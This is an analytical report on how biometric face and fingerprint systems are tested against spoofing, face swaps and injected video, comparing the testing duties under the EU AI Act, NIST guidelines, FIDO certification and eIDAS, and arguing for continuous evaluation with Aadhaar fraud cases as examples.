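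Penetration testers can look for any way into a particular product, without having to cover a standard list of attacks. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* reports that the security company Citadelo spent 16 days attacking Innovatrics' software without access to its source code or internal documents, and failed to bypass its liveness detection. Innovatrics holds a separate certificate for physical spoofs.

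Such a test may find a weakness that no standard anticipated. But two penetration testers may try different attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. Whether they break in also depends partly on their skill and time. Buyers see only selected results under either approach, because the draft standard lets the developer decide whether to publish the report.

### Face swaps that match nobody they imitate

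Developers also test their detectors on collections of fake videos. Schuckers told the October conference that most face swaps in common benchmark datasets don't match the person they are supposed to imitate. Biometric Update's account doesn't include a percentage or the names of the datasets.

Her laboratory's work on face-swap apps shows that a swapped face's appearance can be misleading. One app matched the target in every frame. Another looked convincing at a glance but couldn't follow the person's movements in real time, and none of its frames matched.

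*Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020) found a similar flaw in the preview version of a dataset from Facebook's deepfake detection challenge. After a successful swap, the face should look more like the person imitated than the person in the original video, but many of the fakes did not achieve this convincingly.

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) notes that researchers built most of these datasets to train and test forgery detectors. The flaw matters little for that purpose, because a video counts as fake whether or not anyone would recognise the face. But an attacker trying to pass a bank's face check needs the face to match the customer's, and current software can achieve this. In *FaceSwapGuard* (2025), researchers made 1,000 face-swapped images with two methods, and every commercial matching service they tried accepted more than 90% of them.

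An invented example shows what this can do to a detector's score. Suppose that a benchmark contains 1,000 swaps, of which only 200 match the person imitated:

| Swaps | Number | Missed by the detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the person | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Don't match | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |

The developer would report a miss rate of 9.6%. But the bank's matcher would reject most of the 800 poor swaps anyway, and the detector misses 40% of the swaps that could open an account. A detector trained on such data might also learn to recognise failed swaps instead of successful ones.

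The reported miss rate can also be too high. If a swap fails because the software barely changed the original face, the video may look almost genuine and be harder to detect than a successful swap.

Testers can run every fake through a matcher first and report the miss rate separately for those that match. The matcher needs a genuine image of the person imitated, which is one reason *De-Fake* (2025) introduced a dataset that pairs real faces with swaps made by 18 techniques. ISO/IEC's draft already requires an injected sample to match its target when the attacker is impersonating a specific person. DHS could apply the same condition to the images that companies contribute to its deepfake track.

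## Testing duties in law, guidelines and certification

A standard such as CEN/TS 18099 describes how to test injection detection, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test. That obligation has to come from a law, a guideline that a government applies to its own services, or a certificate that buyers ask for. These can require companies to test a system before it goes into use, retest it after a change, retest it by a fixed date, or monitor it in service. Which of these they require matters because an unchanged system can still become less secure as attackers find new methods.

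### The EU AI Act and the systems it leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main testing duties on providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems or sell them under their own name. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including three biometric ones: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. Remote identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An example is a camera system that checks faces in a railway station against a watchlist.

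The entry excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm a person's claimed identity, such as phone unlocking and a bank's selfie check. Another entry covers systems that recognise people at borders but excludes the verification of travel documents, so a gate that compares a traveller with his passport isn't covered either. An office door that recognises any of 500 employees probably isn't covered, even though it makes one-to-many comparisons, because the employees take part by looking into the camera.

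Lawmakers treated remote identification as a higher risk than verification because it can affect many people who never agreed to it, while verification has a smaller effect on fundamental rights. They classified systems by the danger to the people being scanned, rather than by what an impostor could steal. Most of the attacks in the earlier sections therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, because morphs, fake fingers and injected selfies mainly target verification. The clearest case inside the rules is someone who uses an adversarial pattern to evade a street camera.

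Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must make them resilient to outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. This includes, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples, tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention masks or injected video, though the general duty of resilience could cover them.

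The Act sets no maximum error rate. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and Article 15 requires it to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider of remote identification may assess its own system if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards. Otherwise, an independent "notified body" must assess it.

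The system must undergo that assessment again after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. A self-assessment does not expire, but a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and renewing it requires a reassessment.

Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after sale, and to check whether it still complies. This could reveal that a camera has started to miss people it used to recognise. But successful evasion leaves little trace, because the system records a person on a watchlist whom it fails to recognise as an ordinary passer-by. Article 72 doesn't require the provider to stage new attacks to find such failures.

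None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems already on the market by then, the duties will generally apply only after a significant change in design, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

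### NIST's guidelines for identity checks

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4, covers the bank-style selfie check that the AI Act leaves out. NIST writes the guidelines for US federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. The volume on identity proofing sets these limits for biometric checks:

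| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match rate, one-to-one | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate, one-to-one | 1 in 100 |
| Searches that wrongly return another person, one-to-many | 1 in 1,000 |
| Presentation attacks accepted, remote checks | under 7% |

The median matcher in RIVR-1, the DHS test, just about met the first two limits. NIST also requires that no group, whether defined by sex, age or skin tone, does more than 25% worse than the whole population. If the overall false match rate is 0.01%, a group's rate may not exceed 0.0125%. This limit could be hard to meet if the laboratory draws impostors from the target's own group, since such impostors matched 11 times as often on the median RIVR-1 system.

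The limit for attacks applies to the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks of one type that the whole system accepts. An attack counts as accepted only if it gets past both liveness detection and the matcher. The hypothetical fingerprint reader that accepted 9% of fakes would narrowly fail.

By the earlier rough estimate, the attack that worked best in RIVR-1 would get past a median liveness detector and a good matcher 46% of the time, more than six times the limit. So whether a product passes depends heavily on whether the laboratory tries that attack. NIST requires the test to follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, but its biometric requirements don't list the attacks to use.

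NIST requires independent organisations to test the matching and attack detection software "periodically", but doesn't say how often. Staff who compare faces by eye must be reassessed every year. NIST recommends, but does not require, that companies run their own tests when a supplier updates its algorithms. Companies must publish at least a summary of their biometric test results, which would give buyers more information than a letter confirming a pass.

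The 2025 edition also introduced controls for injection attacks and forged media, which NIST's *Let's Get Digital! Updated Digital Identity Guidelines Are Here* lists among the main changes. The 7% limit applies only to what someone presents to the sensor, and the biometric requirements set no equivalent limit for injected video. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has turned the new requirements into assessment criteria that include injection detection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

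Monitoring in service is mandatory for fraud controls. Companies must keep checking that these controls still work, and the agencies that rely on those companies must periodically review them. Independent exercises in which testers play the attacker are only recommended, as are the new metrics for continuous evaluation that Digital Government Hub's *NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* mentions. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, a set of slides, gives examples such as failure rates and rates of suspected or confirmed fraud. The fraud rates include only fraud that somebody noticed, so ABN AMRO's would have been lower before it discovered the deepfake accounts.

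### How many people FIDO's tests need

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, certifies biometric products through accredited laboratories. Its component programme covers sensors and software built into devices, and its face verification programme covers selfies matched to identity documents. Certification is voluntary, but a login device that uses biometrics needs a certified component to reach level 3 or higher in FIDO's separate device programme.

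The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, version 4.1 (2025), sets the limits below. FIDO measures errors per transaction, which may include several attempts, as a false accept rate (FAR) and a false reject rate (FRR). These correspond to the matcher's two error rates, but FIDO's limits aren't strictly comparable with NIST's.

| Programme and level | Test subjects for matching | FAR | FRR | Attacks accepted, per type |
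|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Component, BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| Component, BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Component, BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Face verification, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Face verification, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% | 7% |

At Level 2 of face verification, the stricter limit on the false rejection rate (FRR) applies when the system reads the reference photo electronically, for example from a passport chip. The looser limit applies when the system uses a photo of the document.

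The number of subjects limits how low an error rate a test can establish. With n subjects there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. If none of the pairs matches falsely, the highest false match rate p still consistent with that result at 80% confidence follows from:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.2, so p ≈ 1.61 / N

For 25 subjects, N is 300 and p is about 0.54%. For 100 subjects, p is about 0.033%, and for 245 it is about 0.005%. The calculation is simplified, because it treats the pairs as independent and ignores that FIDO collects several samples from each subject, but the results fit the limits in the table. The text of version 4.1 contradicts the table by reversing two of these limits, giving BioLevel 2 a FAR limit of 0.01% and BioLevel 1+ a limit of 1%. The table is more plausible, because by this calculation 25 subjects are too few to establish a rate of 0.01%.

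At the levels with 25 subjects, the vendor must also claim a FAR of 0.01% or better, based on its own data. The laboratory checks the vendor's report and compares the claim with its own measurements, but doesn't repeat the larger test. In the component programme, up to four fingers of one volunteer count as separate subjects.

For a phone that accepts any of B enrolled fingers, FIDO calculates the combined rate as 1 − (1 − FAR)ᴮ, the formula for repeated tries, and caps it at 0.01%. A vendor with a FAR of 1 in 50,000 per finger can therefore allow up to five fingers. FIDO notes that the FAR covers only zero-effort impostors, so it doesn't measure how a system would respond to dedicated attacks.

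### Which attacks FIDO tests

For those attacks, the laboratory uses 14 types of presentation attack, six at the easier level A and eight at level B, with 15 subjects. The system has to stay within the limit for every type. A face verification system must also accept fewer than 4% of all attacks combined. If the laboratory tries each type equally often, a system could accept 7% of the attacks for seven of the 14 types and still pass, but not for eight.

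FIDO has changed these rules several times. A draft from early 2018 allowed up to 50% of attacks of some types to succeed. FIDO lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, then introduced a choice between 15% and 7% in 2021. In 2023 it added deepfake videos to the presentation attacks. A vendor applying for a new certificate today therefore faces a harder test than one that applied in 2018.

For injection attacks, however, version 4.1 requires a face verification vendor to document its protection against injected and replayed video, and the laboratory checks only that the documentation meets the requirement. Future versions may add penetration testing. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification*, a page that promotes the programme, lists injection attacks among the threats for which the certification "includes testing", which overstates the testing done under version 4.1.

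Stephanie Schuckers outlined version 5.0 at the October 2026 conference where she also spoke about face swaps. According to Biometric Update, it brings face verification closer to NIST's guidelines, with more test subjects at Level 2 and lower limits for FAR and FRR. The article gives no figures and doesn't mention a change to injection testing. By the simplified calculation, showing a false match rate of 0.01% would take about 180 people instead of 100. In August 2026, the FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1 as active.

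### FIDO's renewals and software updates

Version 1.5 of the FIDO Alliance's (2024) certification policy requires a face verification product to be certified again after three years, with a six-month grace period. One of the first certificates, issued to iProov on 24 July 2024, expires on 24 January 2028, which appears to include the grace period (FIDO Alliance, 2024). The certificate records a FAR of 0.021%, an FRR of 0.14% and no accepted attacks. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* specifies that these results are for version 9.0.3 of the software.

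If a face verification vendor makes a significant software update or someone finds a vulnerability, the vendor has to write an impact report. FIDO then decides whether the change is harmless, needs a "delta" certification or needs a completely new certification. A delta certification updates the existing certificate but doesn't extend its expiry date. The vendor must first recognise that an update is significant, which may be difficult with a neural network, because retraining can improve its results on one attack and worsen them on another. The results of JIIOV's fingerprint detector changed in this way between 2023 and 2025, though retraining may not have been the cause.

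FIDO now has a separate policy for face verification, so some of these details may have changed. However, the FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists version 1.5 as active for components.

The policy sets no expiry date for component certificates. If a vendor makes a major software change that affects matching but keeps the same sensor, the laboratory can retest it with data from the earlier test, provided the vendor has never received that data. Any difference in the results comes from the software, as with NIST's handmade morphs, but the old data can't include attacks developed since the earlier test. A minor software change that doesn't affect matching performance needs only a justification from the vendor, and the policy has no separate rule for changes that make liveness detection worse.

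When FIDO publishes new requirements, the old version normally remains available for six months. In an emergency, such as a widespread new threat, FIDO can withdraw it immediately. Either way, the withdrawal affects only new and delta certifications. FIDO can also suspend an existing certificate and demand a delta certification. It removes the suspended product from its public list without announcing the suspension, so buyers can't tell from the list whether a missing product was suspended or never certified.

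### eIDAS and remote identity proofing in Europe

Some European companies must follow stricter rules for checking identities than those in the AI Act. The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, revised in 2024, covers qualified trust service providers, whose services include issuing certificates for electronic signatures that have the same legal effect as handwritten ones. Someone who obtained such a certificate in another person's name could sign contracts as that person. The suspect in the Spanish face-swap case was trying to deceive a company that issues digital certificates.

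The regulation allows these companies to identify customers remotely if the method gives a high level of confidence and an independent conformity assessment body confirms this. The regulation lists no biometric attacks or error rates. ETSI TS 119 461, an identity-proofing specification from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets more detailed requirements. According to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*, the specification was on track to require high-level certification for both presentation and injection attacks.

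For injection attacks, that means a test under CEN/TS 18099. Unissey, a liveness detection company, had passed at the substantial level and hoped to reach the high level in 2026. Such a laboratory test would cover what FIDO leaves untested when it checks only documents. It wouldn't help ABN AMRO's customers directly, because banks open accounts under anti-money-laundering law rather than as trust service providers.

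Qualified providers must undergo an audit at least every 24 months, and the supervisor can order one at any time. Providers must also inform the supervisor at least a month before changing the service. These duties have set time limits, whereas NIST says only "periodically". However, an audit doesn't necessarily include a new attack test. The auditor may examine an existing laboratory certificate and the company's procedures, in which case the audit's value depends on the quality of that evidence.

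In Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*, Chris Allgrove of the laboratory Ingenium argues that the organisation that assesses conformity should be clearly separate from the one that runs the tests. He warns that commercial interests could otherwise weaken the assessment. His laboratory would benefit from more required testing, but the concern is reasonable because the company under assessment pays for the work.

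### An attack invented next year

Suppose several systems pass their tests in October 2026 and someone invents a successful new attack in 2027. A fingerprint reader with a FIDO component certificate might never be tested against it, as long as the hardware stays the same and FIDO doesn't suspend the certificate. A face verification product could go without a new test until its renewal, about three years after the first one. Even then, the test would include the new attack only if FIDO had added it to the requirements or the laboratory had chosen it as one of the 14 types. FIDO's rule on vulnerabilities could bring the test forward, but only if the vendor or FIDO treats a new spoof as a software vulnerability.

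A company that follows NIST's guidelines has to repeat its tests at some point, but it could use the same attacks each time. If a new attack causes visible fraud, the duty to monitor should lead the company to respond. If nobody notices the fraud, only the recommended attack exercises are likely to reveal it, and the company may skip those.

The provider of a remote identification system sold in the EU after December 2027 must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it learns that the system no longer meets Article 15, even without a new test. But a provider that assessed its own system has no deadline for looking for new attacks. The high-risk rules do not require initial or repeat testing for one-to-one verification.

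Qualified trust service providers are the most likely to be tested against the new attack early, because an audit is due by October 2028 and CEN/TS 18099 lets evaluators look for weaknesses instead of repeating a fixed set of images. The audit could still omit the attack if the provider submits an older certificate that is still valid.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Attacks covered | Error limits | Who tests | What triggers a new test |
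|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems, but not of one-to-one verification | Adversarial examples where appropriate, and a general duty to resist attacks | None; the provider sets thresholds | The provider or a notified body | Substantial modification; certificate expiry after at most four years if a notified body was involved. Monitoring required |
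| NIST SP 800-63-4 | US federal agencies and their identity providers; others voluntarily | Presentation attacks tested; controls required for injection | FMR 0.01%, FNMR 1%, IAPAR under 7% | Independent organisations | "Periodically", with no interval. Monitoring of fraud controls required |
| FIDO component certification | Vendors that apply | 14 types of presentation attack | FAR 0.01% or 1%, FRR 5% or 7%, IAPAR 7% or 15% | Accredited laboratory | Certain hardware and software changes; no expiry date |
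| FIDO face verification, version 4.1 | Vendors that apply | 14 types of presentation attack; documents only for injection | FAR 0.033% or 1%, FRR 5% or 7%, IAPAR 7% per type and under 4% overall | Accredited laboratory | Expiry after three years plus six months' grace; earlier if FIDO requires it after a change or vulnerability |
| eIDAS with ETSI TS 119 461 | Qualified trust service providers | Presentation and injection attacks | None in eIDAS; ETSI was due to require high-level certification | Laboratories, with a separate conformity assessment | Audit at least every 24 months or when the supervisor orders one; advance notice of changes, but no automatic attack test |

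## The argument for continuous evaluation, premise by premise

NIST recommends metrics for "continuous evaluation", and DHS wants to develop an "ongoing evaluation framework" for deepfake detectors, according to Biometric Update. Phrases like these can refer to at least four activities that reveal different faults.

### Four activities with one name

An open benchmark accepts new software at any time. After a single round in 2014, NIST reopened its face recognition test indefinitely, though developers could submit at most once every 120 days, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*. The University of Bologna had already followed four fingerprint competitions with a permanent online test in 2009, described in Biometric System Laboratory's *FVC-onGoing*. The platform now covers morph detection too.

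According to FVC-onGoing's *Benchmarks*, the secret images in each benchmark never change, and any new images form a new benchmark. A better score therefore can't come from easier images. But the same rule also excludes every attack invented later, until the laboratory sets up another benchmark.

The other activities are recurring rounds, certificates that expire, and attack testing and monitoring of the live system.

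| Activity | Examples | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open benchmark | NIST's morph test, FVC-onGoing | Whether a new version does better than the old one on the same attacks | Attacks the organisers haven't added, and faults in a customer's installation |
| Recurring rounds | LivDet, RIVR | How current products cope with new attacks | Changes between rounds, and long-term progress if all the attacks change |
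| Expiring certificate | FIDO face verification | Whether a product still passes at renewal | New weaknesses before renewal, and attacks outside the laboratory's list |
| Attack testing and monitoring of the live system | Penetration tests, fraud reports | Faults in the whole service, and fraud that leaves traces | Attacks that testers don't try and that look like ordinary use |

### The five premises

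The argument for repeated testing runs as follows:

1. Accuracy with ordinary users doesn't measure resistance to attack.
2. New attacks appear after a test.
3. Detectors often fail on attacks unlike those in their training data.
4. Vendors change their software after a test.
5. In a system with many users, an attacker can reuse one weakness against many people.

If all five premises are true, a single test before deployment can't show that a large system is still secure a few years later. But they require different kinds of testing. After a software change, it's enough to run the old test again, while new attacks require new test samples or people who try to break in. Scale affects how much testing is worth paying for.

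The earlier cases support the first two premises. Accurate face matchers accepted nearly every copied photo, and the most accurate fingerprint detector of 2021 missed far more ScreenSpoof fakes, a kind that was new at the time, than ordinary ones.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that researchers may have overlooked their reflected-face attack because it falls between the usual definitions. A laboratory that tests against a list of known attack types could miss such an attack every time it renews a certificate.

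Publishing test results may also help attackers. A criminal could use a table of miss rates by product and attack type to choose which bank to target and how. Withholding such details, as NIST did with most of its attack types and DHS with company names, makes attacks harder to plan but also keeps buyers from avoiding weak products. Testers could compromise by naming the company and publishing its worst miss rate, but withholding the attack type until the company has had time to fix the problem. Secrecy mainly hinders less skilled attackers, since a skilled one who can download the bank's app may find the weakness anyway.

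### Detectors outside their training data

Researchers test whether a liveness detector can handle unfamiliar material by training it on some collections of images and testing it on another. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses four public collections. The researchers train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each collection has served as the test. They report the half total error rate:

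half total error rate = (share of attacks accepted + share of genuine samples rejected) / 2

A detector that guessed at random would score about 50%.

Some recent detectors do little better than that. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) reports results for detectors that were each trained on one dataset and tested on others with unfamiliar attacks and recording conditions. Accuracy fell to between 35% and 70% in most combinations, and several detectors had average error rates of 43% to 52%.

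*DIME* (2026) gives a much more encouraging result. Its network first learned general features from many face images. When it was then trained on three of the public collections and tested on the fourth, its half total error rate averaged 8.11%, compared with 11.32% for a simpler way of learning from the same face images.

The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because training on three collections gives a detector more variety than training on one. The four collections in the *DIME* test also contain only printed photos and screens, so the test covers new cameras and lighting more than new kinds of attack. Even so, an average of 8.11% means that at least one of the two error rates was 8.11% or higher, well above the 3% limits in DHS's first round.

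*DINOFAS* (2026) attributes such failures to training most detectors to sort samples into genuine and fake, which leads them to learn peculiarities of the known attacks and of the dataset. The paper proposes concentrating on genuine faces instead. In principle, a detector that had learned the features of genuine faces well enough could reject an attack it had never seen. If this worked, it would weaken the case for constant retesting, though someone would still have to try new attacks to find out whether it did.

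### Attackers who know the defence

Cross-dataset tests can still understate the danger, because the people who made the datasets, unlike an adaptive attacker, weren't trying to fool the particular detector under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developers change the defence, they need to test it against a new attack that takes the change into account.

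In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around 13 published defences against adversarial inputs. The developers of these defences had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people have to tailor each attack to the defence, and that this work can't be automated.

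These were not liveness detectors, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for a bank's selfie check. But Sharif and colleagues had found the same pattern with face matchers, when their new glasses overcame defences that had stopped the old ones. Two 2025 papers on language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, likewise warn against judging a defence by attacks that don't adapt to it.

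This limits what an open benchmark can do. NIST can easily run a new detector on stored images, but nobody designed those images to defeat that detector. A good score shows that the detector resists old attacks, and only people who study it can find out what else would defeat it.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also recommends counting the best attack for each image instead of the best attack overall. Applied to biometrics, let s(a, v) be 1 if attack a works for victim v and 0 if it fails:

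best single attack = maximum over a of [average over v of s(a, v)]

best attack for each victim = average over v of [maximum over a of s(a, v)]

Suppose a tester tries three attacks on 100 people's accounts, and each attack succeeds against ten of them, or 10%. If each attack succeeds against different people, an attacker who can try all three succeeds against 30%. The liveness standard reports a separate miss rate for each type of attack, so it would show 10% three times but not the combined 30%.

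### Tuning software to a repeated test

Developers can also learn from a test they take repeatedly. Biometric System Laboratory shows participants their results privately and lets them decide whether to publish. Suppose a developer submits ten different but equally good morph detectors, each with a true miss rate of 20%, to a benchmark of 100 morphs. Chance alone moves each result by about four percentage points, because:

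√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

If the ten results vary independently, the best will have a miss rate of about 14%. The developer can publish that one and keep the other nine private. With 10,000 morphs, the best result would be about 19.4%, because luck affects a larger test much less.

NIST's 120-day rule also helps, since it allows only about three submissions a year. Keeping the images secret helps less if the developer already knows the attack method, as the University of Bologna's morph detector showed.

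A tester can check for tuning by using both old and new attacks. If a detector keeps improving on the old attacks but not on new ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the test. The tester also needs the old attacks to measure progress, which isn't possible with a completely new set.

### Software that changes after the test

Vendors clearly change their software. NIST logged new versions of secunet's morph detector in February 2025 and January 2026. A change matters if it makes the earlier result misleading. That result can overstate or understate how well the new version performs, as the mixed results of JIIOV's fingerprint detector suggest.

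For passive software, a vendor can check this fairly easily by running every new version on stored attacks before release and looking for new errors. Active systems are harder to retest because people have to use them during the test, and a change to the on-screen instructions can alter the results as much as a change to the detector.

### One weakness and 1.34 billion people

India's identity system, Aadhaar, is a good example of what scale adds. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs it, reports about 1.34 billion holders (UIDAI (2026)). People use its face authentication to claim pensions, activate SIM cards and receive benefits. UIDAI (2025) recorded 282.9 million face authentications in November 2025, or about 9.4 million a day, more than twice as many as a year earlier. By September 2026 the total since 2021 had passed five billion, according to Zee News' *No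 more extra apps; check how UIDAI’s Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK, Sandbox* (2026).

These figures don't show how many attempts are attacks. If one in 100,000 is, a month like November 2025 would contain about 2,829 attacks. The table assumes that each attacker has a copy good enough to fool the matcher, and it applies three miss rates, none of which comes from Aadhaar's own detector.

| Miss rate | Successful attacks in a month |
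|---|---|
| 1% | 28 |
| 7%, the limit in NIST's guidelines | 198 |
| 47%, the median for the most successful attack in RIVR-1 | 1,330 |

Making the detector stricter would create a problem on the same scale. For each percentage point added to its false-alarm rate, it would reject about 2.8 million more genuine attempts a month.

So far this shows only that a large system has more of everything. If the share of attacks and the miss rate are the same, each person's risk is no higher than in a small system. Reuse changes that, because an attacker has to find a weakness only once. If finding it costs F, each further victim costs c, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success brings in g, the profit from n victims is:

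profit = n × (p × g − c) − F

The attack is profitable once the number of victims, n, exceeds F / (p × g − c). Using invented figures, suppose finding the weakness costs 500,000 rupees (F), each victim costs another 2,500 (c), half the attempts succeed (p), and each success brings in 25,000 rupees (g). The attacker then breaks even at 50 victims, so a company with 40 customers wouldn't be worth attacking, but a national system would. If each success brought in 250,000 rupees, five victims would be enough. The larger gain matters because India may soon allow face authentication for high-value payments, according to *National Payment Corporation Of India May Allow Aadhaar-Based Face Authentication Mechanism* (Free Press Journal, 2025).

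Shared software makes attacks easier to reuse. In September 2026 UIDAI launched a face authentication kit that banks and other companies can build into their own apps. UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said partners could run authentication on their own servers, so that a problem at one bank wouldn't expose UIDAI's systems, according to The Indian Express' *UIDAI rolls out face authentication software to ease digital onboarding* (2026). This may contain a break-in at one bank, but a spoof that fools the kit's liveness detection would probably work in every app that uses the same version. One thorough test and one update could also protect all those apps, provided the banks install it.

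UIDAI tests and regulates parts of the system. TelecomTalk's *Aadhaar World’s Largest Biometric ID System With 134 Crore Live Holders* (2026) lists three kinds of audit and a requirement to use certified devices. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar biometric testing ramps up with UIDAI challenge, PAD compliance* reports that fingerprint scanners need certified spoof detection. UIDAI (2026) has also held a face-matching competition, but it tested whether software recognises people as they age. UIDAI (2025) invited start-ups and universities to develop detectors for masks, morphs, deepfakes and adversarial inputs. None of these announcements gives a miss rate for the current face check, so the public can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

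### Laboratory results and real fraud

In the Gujarat police case, a gang allegedly attacked Aadhaar by playing deepfake videos to a camera. NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reports that the gang got past the live-face check and replaced the mobile numbers linked to victims' identities. The gang then received the one-time passwords, opened bank accounts and took out loans in the victims' names.

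The reported scale was modest. Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) puts most loans at 25,000 to 50,000 rupees and the gang's annual income at 1 to 1.5 million rupees. If all its income came from such loans, the gang took out 20 to 60 a year. It had to collect personal data on each victim, and investigators found that some operators of Aadhaar equipment had helped for a commission. The effort and expense per victim may therefore have limited the fraud more than the detector did.

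This supports the objection that laboratory results don't predict fraud. A laboratory test measures what happens when someone tries an attack, but not how many people will try it, what data they need or whom they can bribe. A vendor can halve its miss rate without halving fraud if criminals are getting in another way.

But fraud figures can't replace laboratory figures, because they include only the cases that someone notices. The Gujarat fraud came to light after a businessman stopped receiving one-time passwords, and by then the gang had taken out loans in his name. A low miss rate and a low fraud rate together are better evidence than either alone, and investigators can use a gap between them to decide where to look.

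Averages over all users can also hide the accounts that matter most. Godha (2026), in *Rajasthan ATS Busts Aadhaar Fraud Racket Using Fake Biometrics, Mastermind Arrested*, reports that police found a man at an illegal Aadhaar centre using fake fingerprints to log in to two other people's operator accounts. They also found hundreds of enrolment receipts. A copy of one operator's fingerprint may thus allow many false enrolments, while a copy of an ordinary holder's fingerprint gives access only to that person's account. Operator logins therefore deserve stricter testing than their small share of traffic would suggest.

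### How often to test

Testing costs money, so "continuous" can't mean constant. Suppose a test costs K and a company repeats it every T months. New successful attacks appear at a rate of r per month, and each causes losses of L per month until a test finds it. On average an attack appears halfway between two tests, so it lasts for T / 2 months. The total monthly cost is:

cost = K / T + r × L × T / 2

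This is lowest when:

T = √(2K / (r × L))

If a test costs $50,000 and one new successful attack appears every two years, a large bank that would lose $100,000 a month from such an attack should test about every five months. A small company that would lose $1,000 a month should test about every four years. The bank should test ten times as often as the company because its losses would be 100 times as large.

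The amounts are invented, and the formula assumes that every test finds the new attack, that the company fixes it at once and that nothing else would reveal it. Real tests miss some attacks, which makes each test worth less. Still, the formula shows why scale strengthens the case for frequent testing, though it doesn't justify the same schedule for everyone.

Small vendors have a more serious complaint, since they must spread the cost over fewer customers. A test of injection detection at the European "substantial" level takes at least 25 person-days. A vendor that released a new version every month and repeated the full test each time would need at least 300 person-days of testing a year, more than one full-time employee works in a year. If buyers demanded this, some good products from small vendors might disappear.

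Free public tests such as NIST's reduce this problem for passive software. Vendors can also automate the old attacks for every release and save the expensive manual attacks for major changes and fixed intervals. That leaves some risk, because a vendor may misjudge which changes are major.

Even with rounds of testing only six months apart, Aadhaar would carry out about 1.7 billion face checks between rounds at its November 2025 rate. It therefore also needs monitoring that can detect a new pattern of fraud within days.

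### Other ways to spend the money

For some attacks, changing the design is better than any amount of testing. For example, a passport office that can afford either live enrolment or a better morph detector should usually choose live enrolment.

A second factor is useful only if an attacker who gets past the first can't then change the second. In the Gujarat case, fooling the face check let the gang change the phone number that received the one-time password, so the password gave no extra protection. Testing the liveness detector alone would not reveal this flaw, but someone attacking the whole live service could find it.

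Human checks also have weaknesses. People often accept good morphs, and some staff in Gujarat were allegedly taking money from the gang.

Aadhaar holders can also lock their biometrics, which prevents anyone from using them for authentication. NDTV reports that police recommended this after the first arrests. The lock works no matter how good the fake is, but only for holders who turn it on. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar offline verification expands as biometric security use grows* (2026) reports 46 million biometric lock and unlock transactions through the Aadhaar app. Even if each came from a different person, that would be only 3.4% of holders.

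A system can use a stricter detector if the honest users it rejects have another way to identify themselves. UIDAI notes that Indian law requires an alternative for welfare recipients whose authentication fails. But an impostor can try the alternative too, so it also needs testing.

### Who benefits from more testing

Laboratories earn money from tests, and vendors with good results want buyers to demand testing. Chris Allgrove said in a webinar with iProov executives that every vendor he had spoken to claimed 99.9% accuracy. Those claims are a fair reason to want independent figures, although Allgrove has a financial interest because his laboratory sells them.

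The same interests can distort the evidence. Biometric Update's account of the webinar cites iProov for a 1,151% increase in injection attacks over a year, but iProov's own release gives that figure for iOS devices in the second half of 2025. A reader of the account would overestimate the threat.

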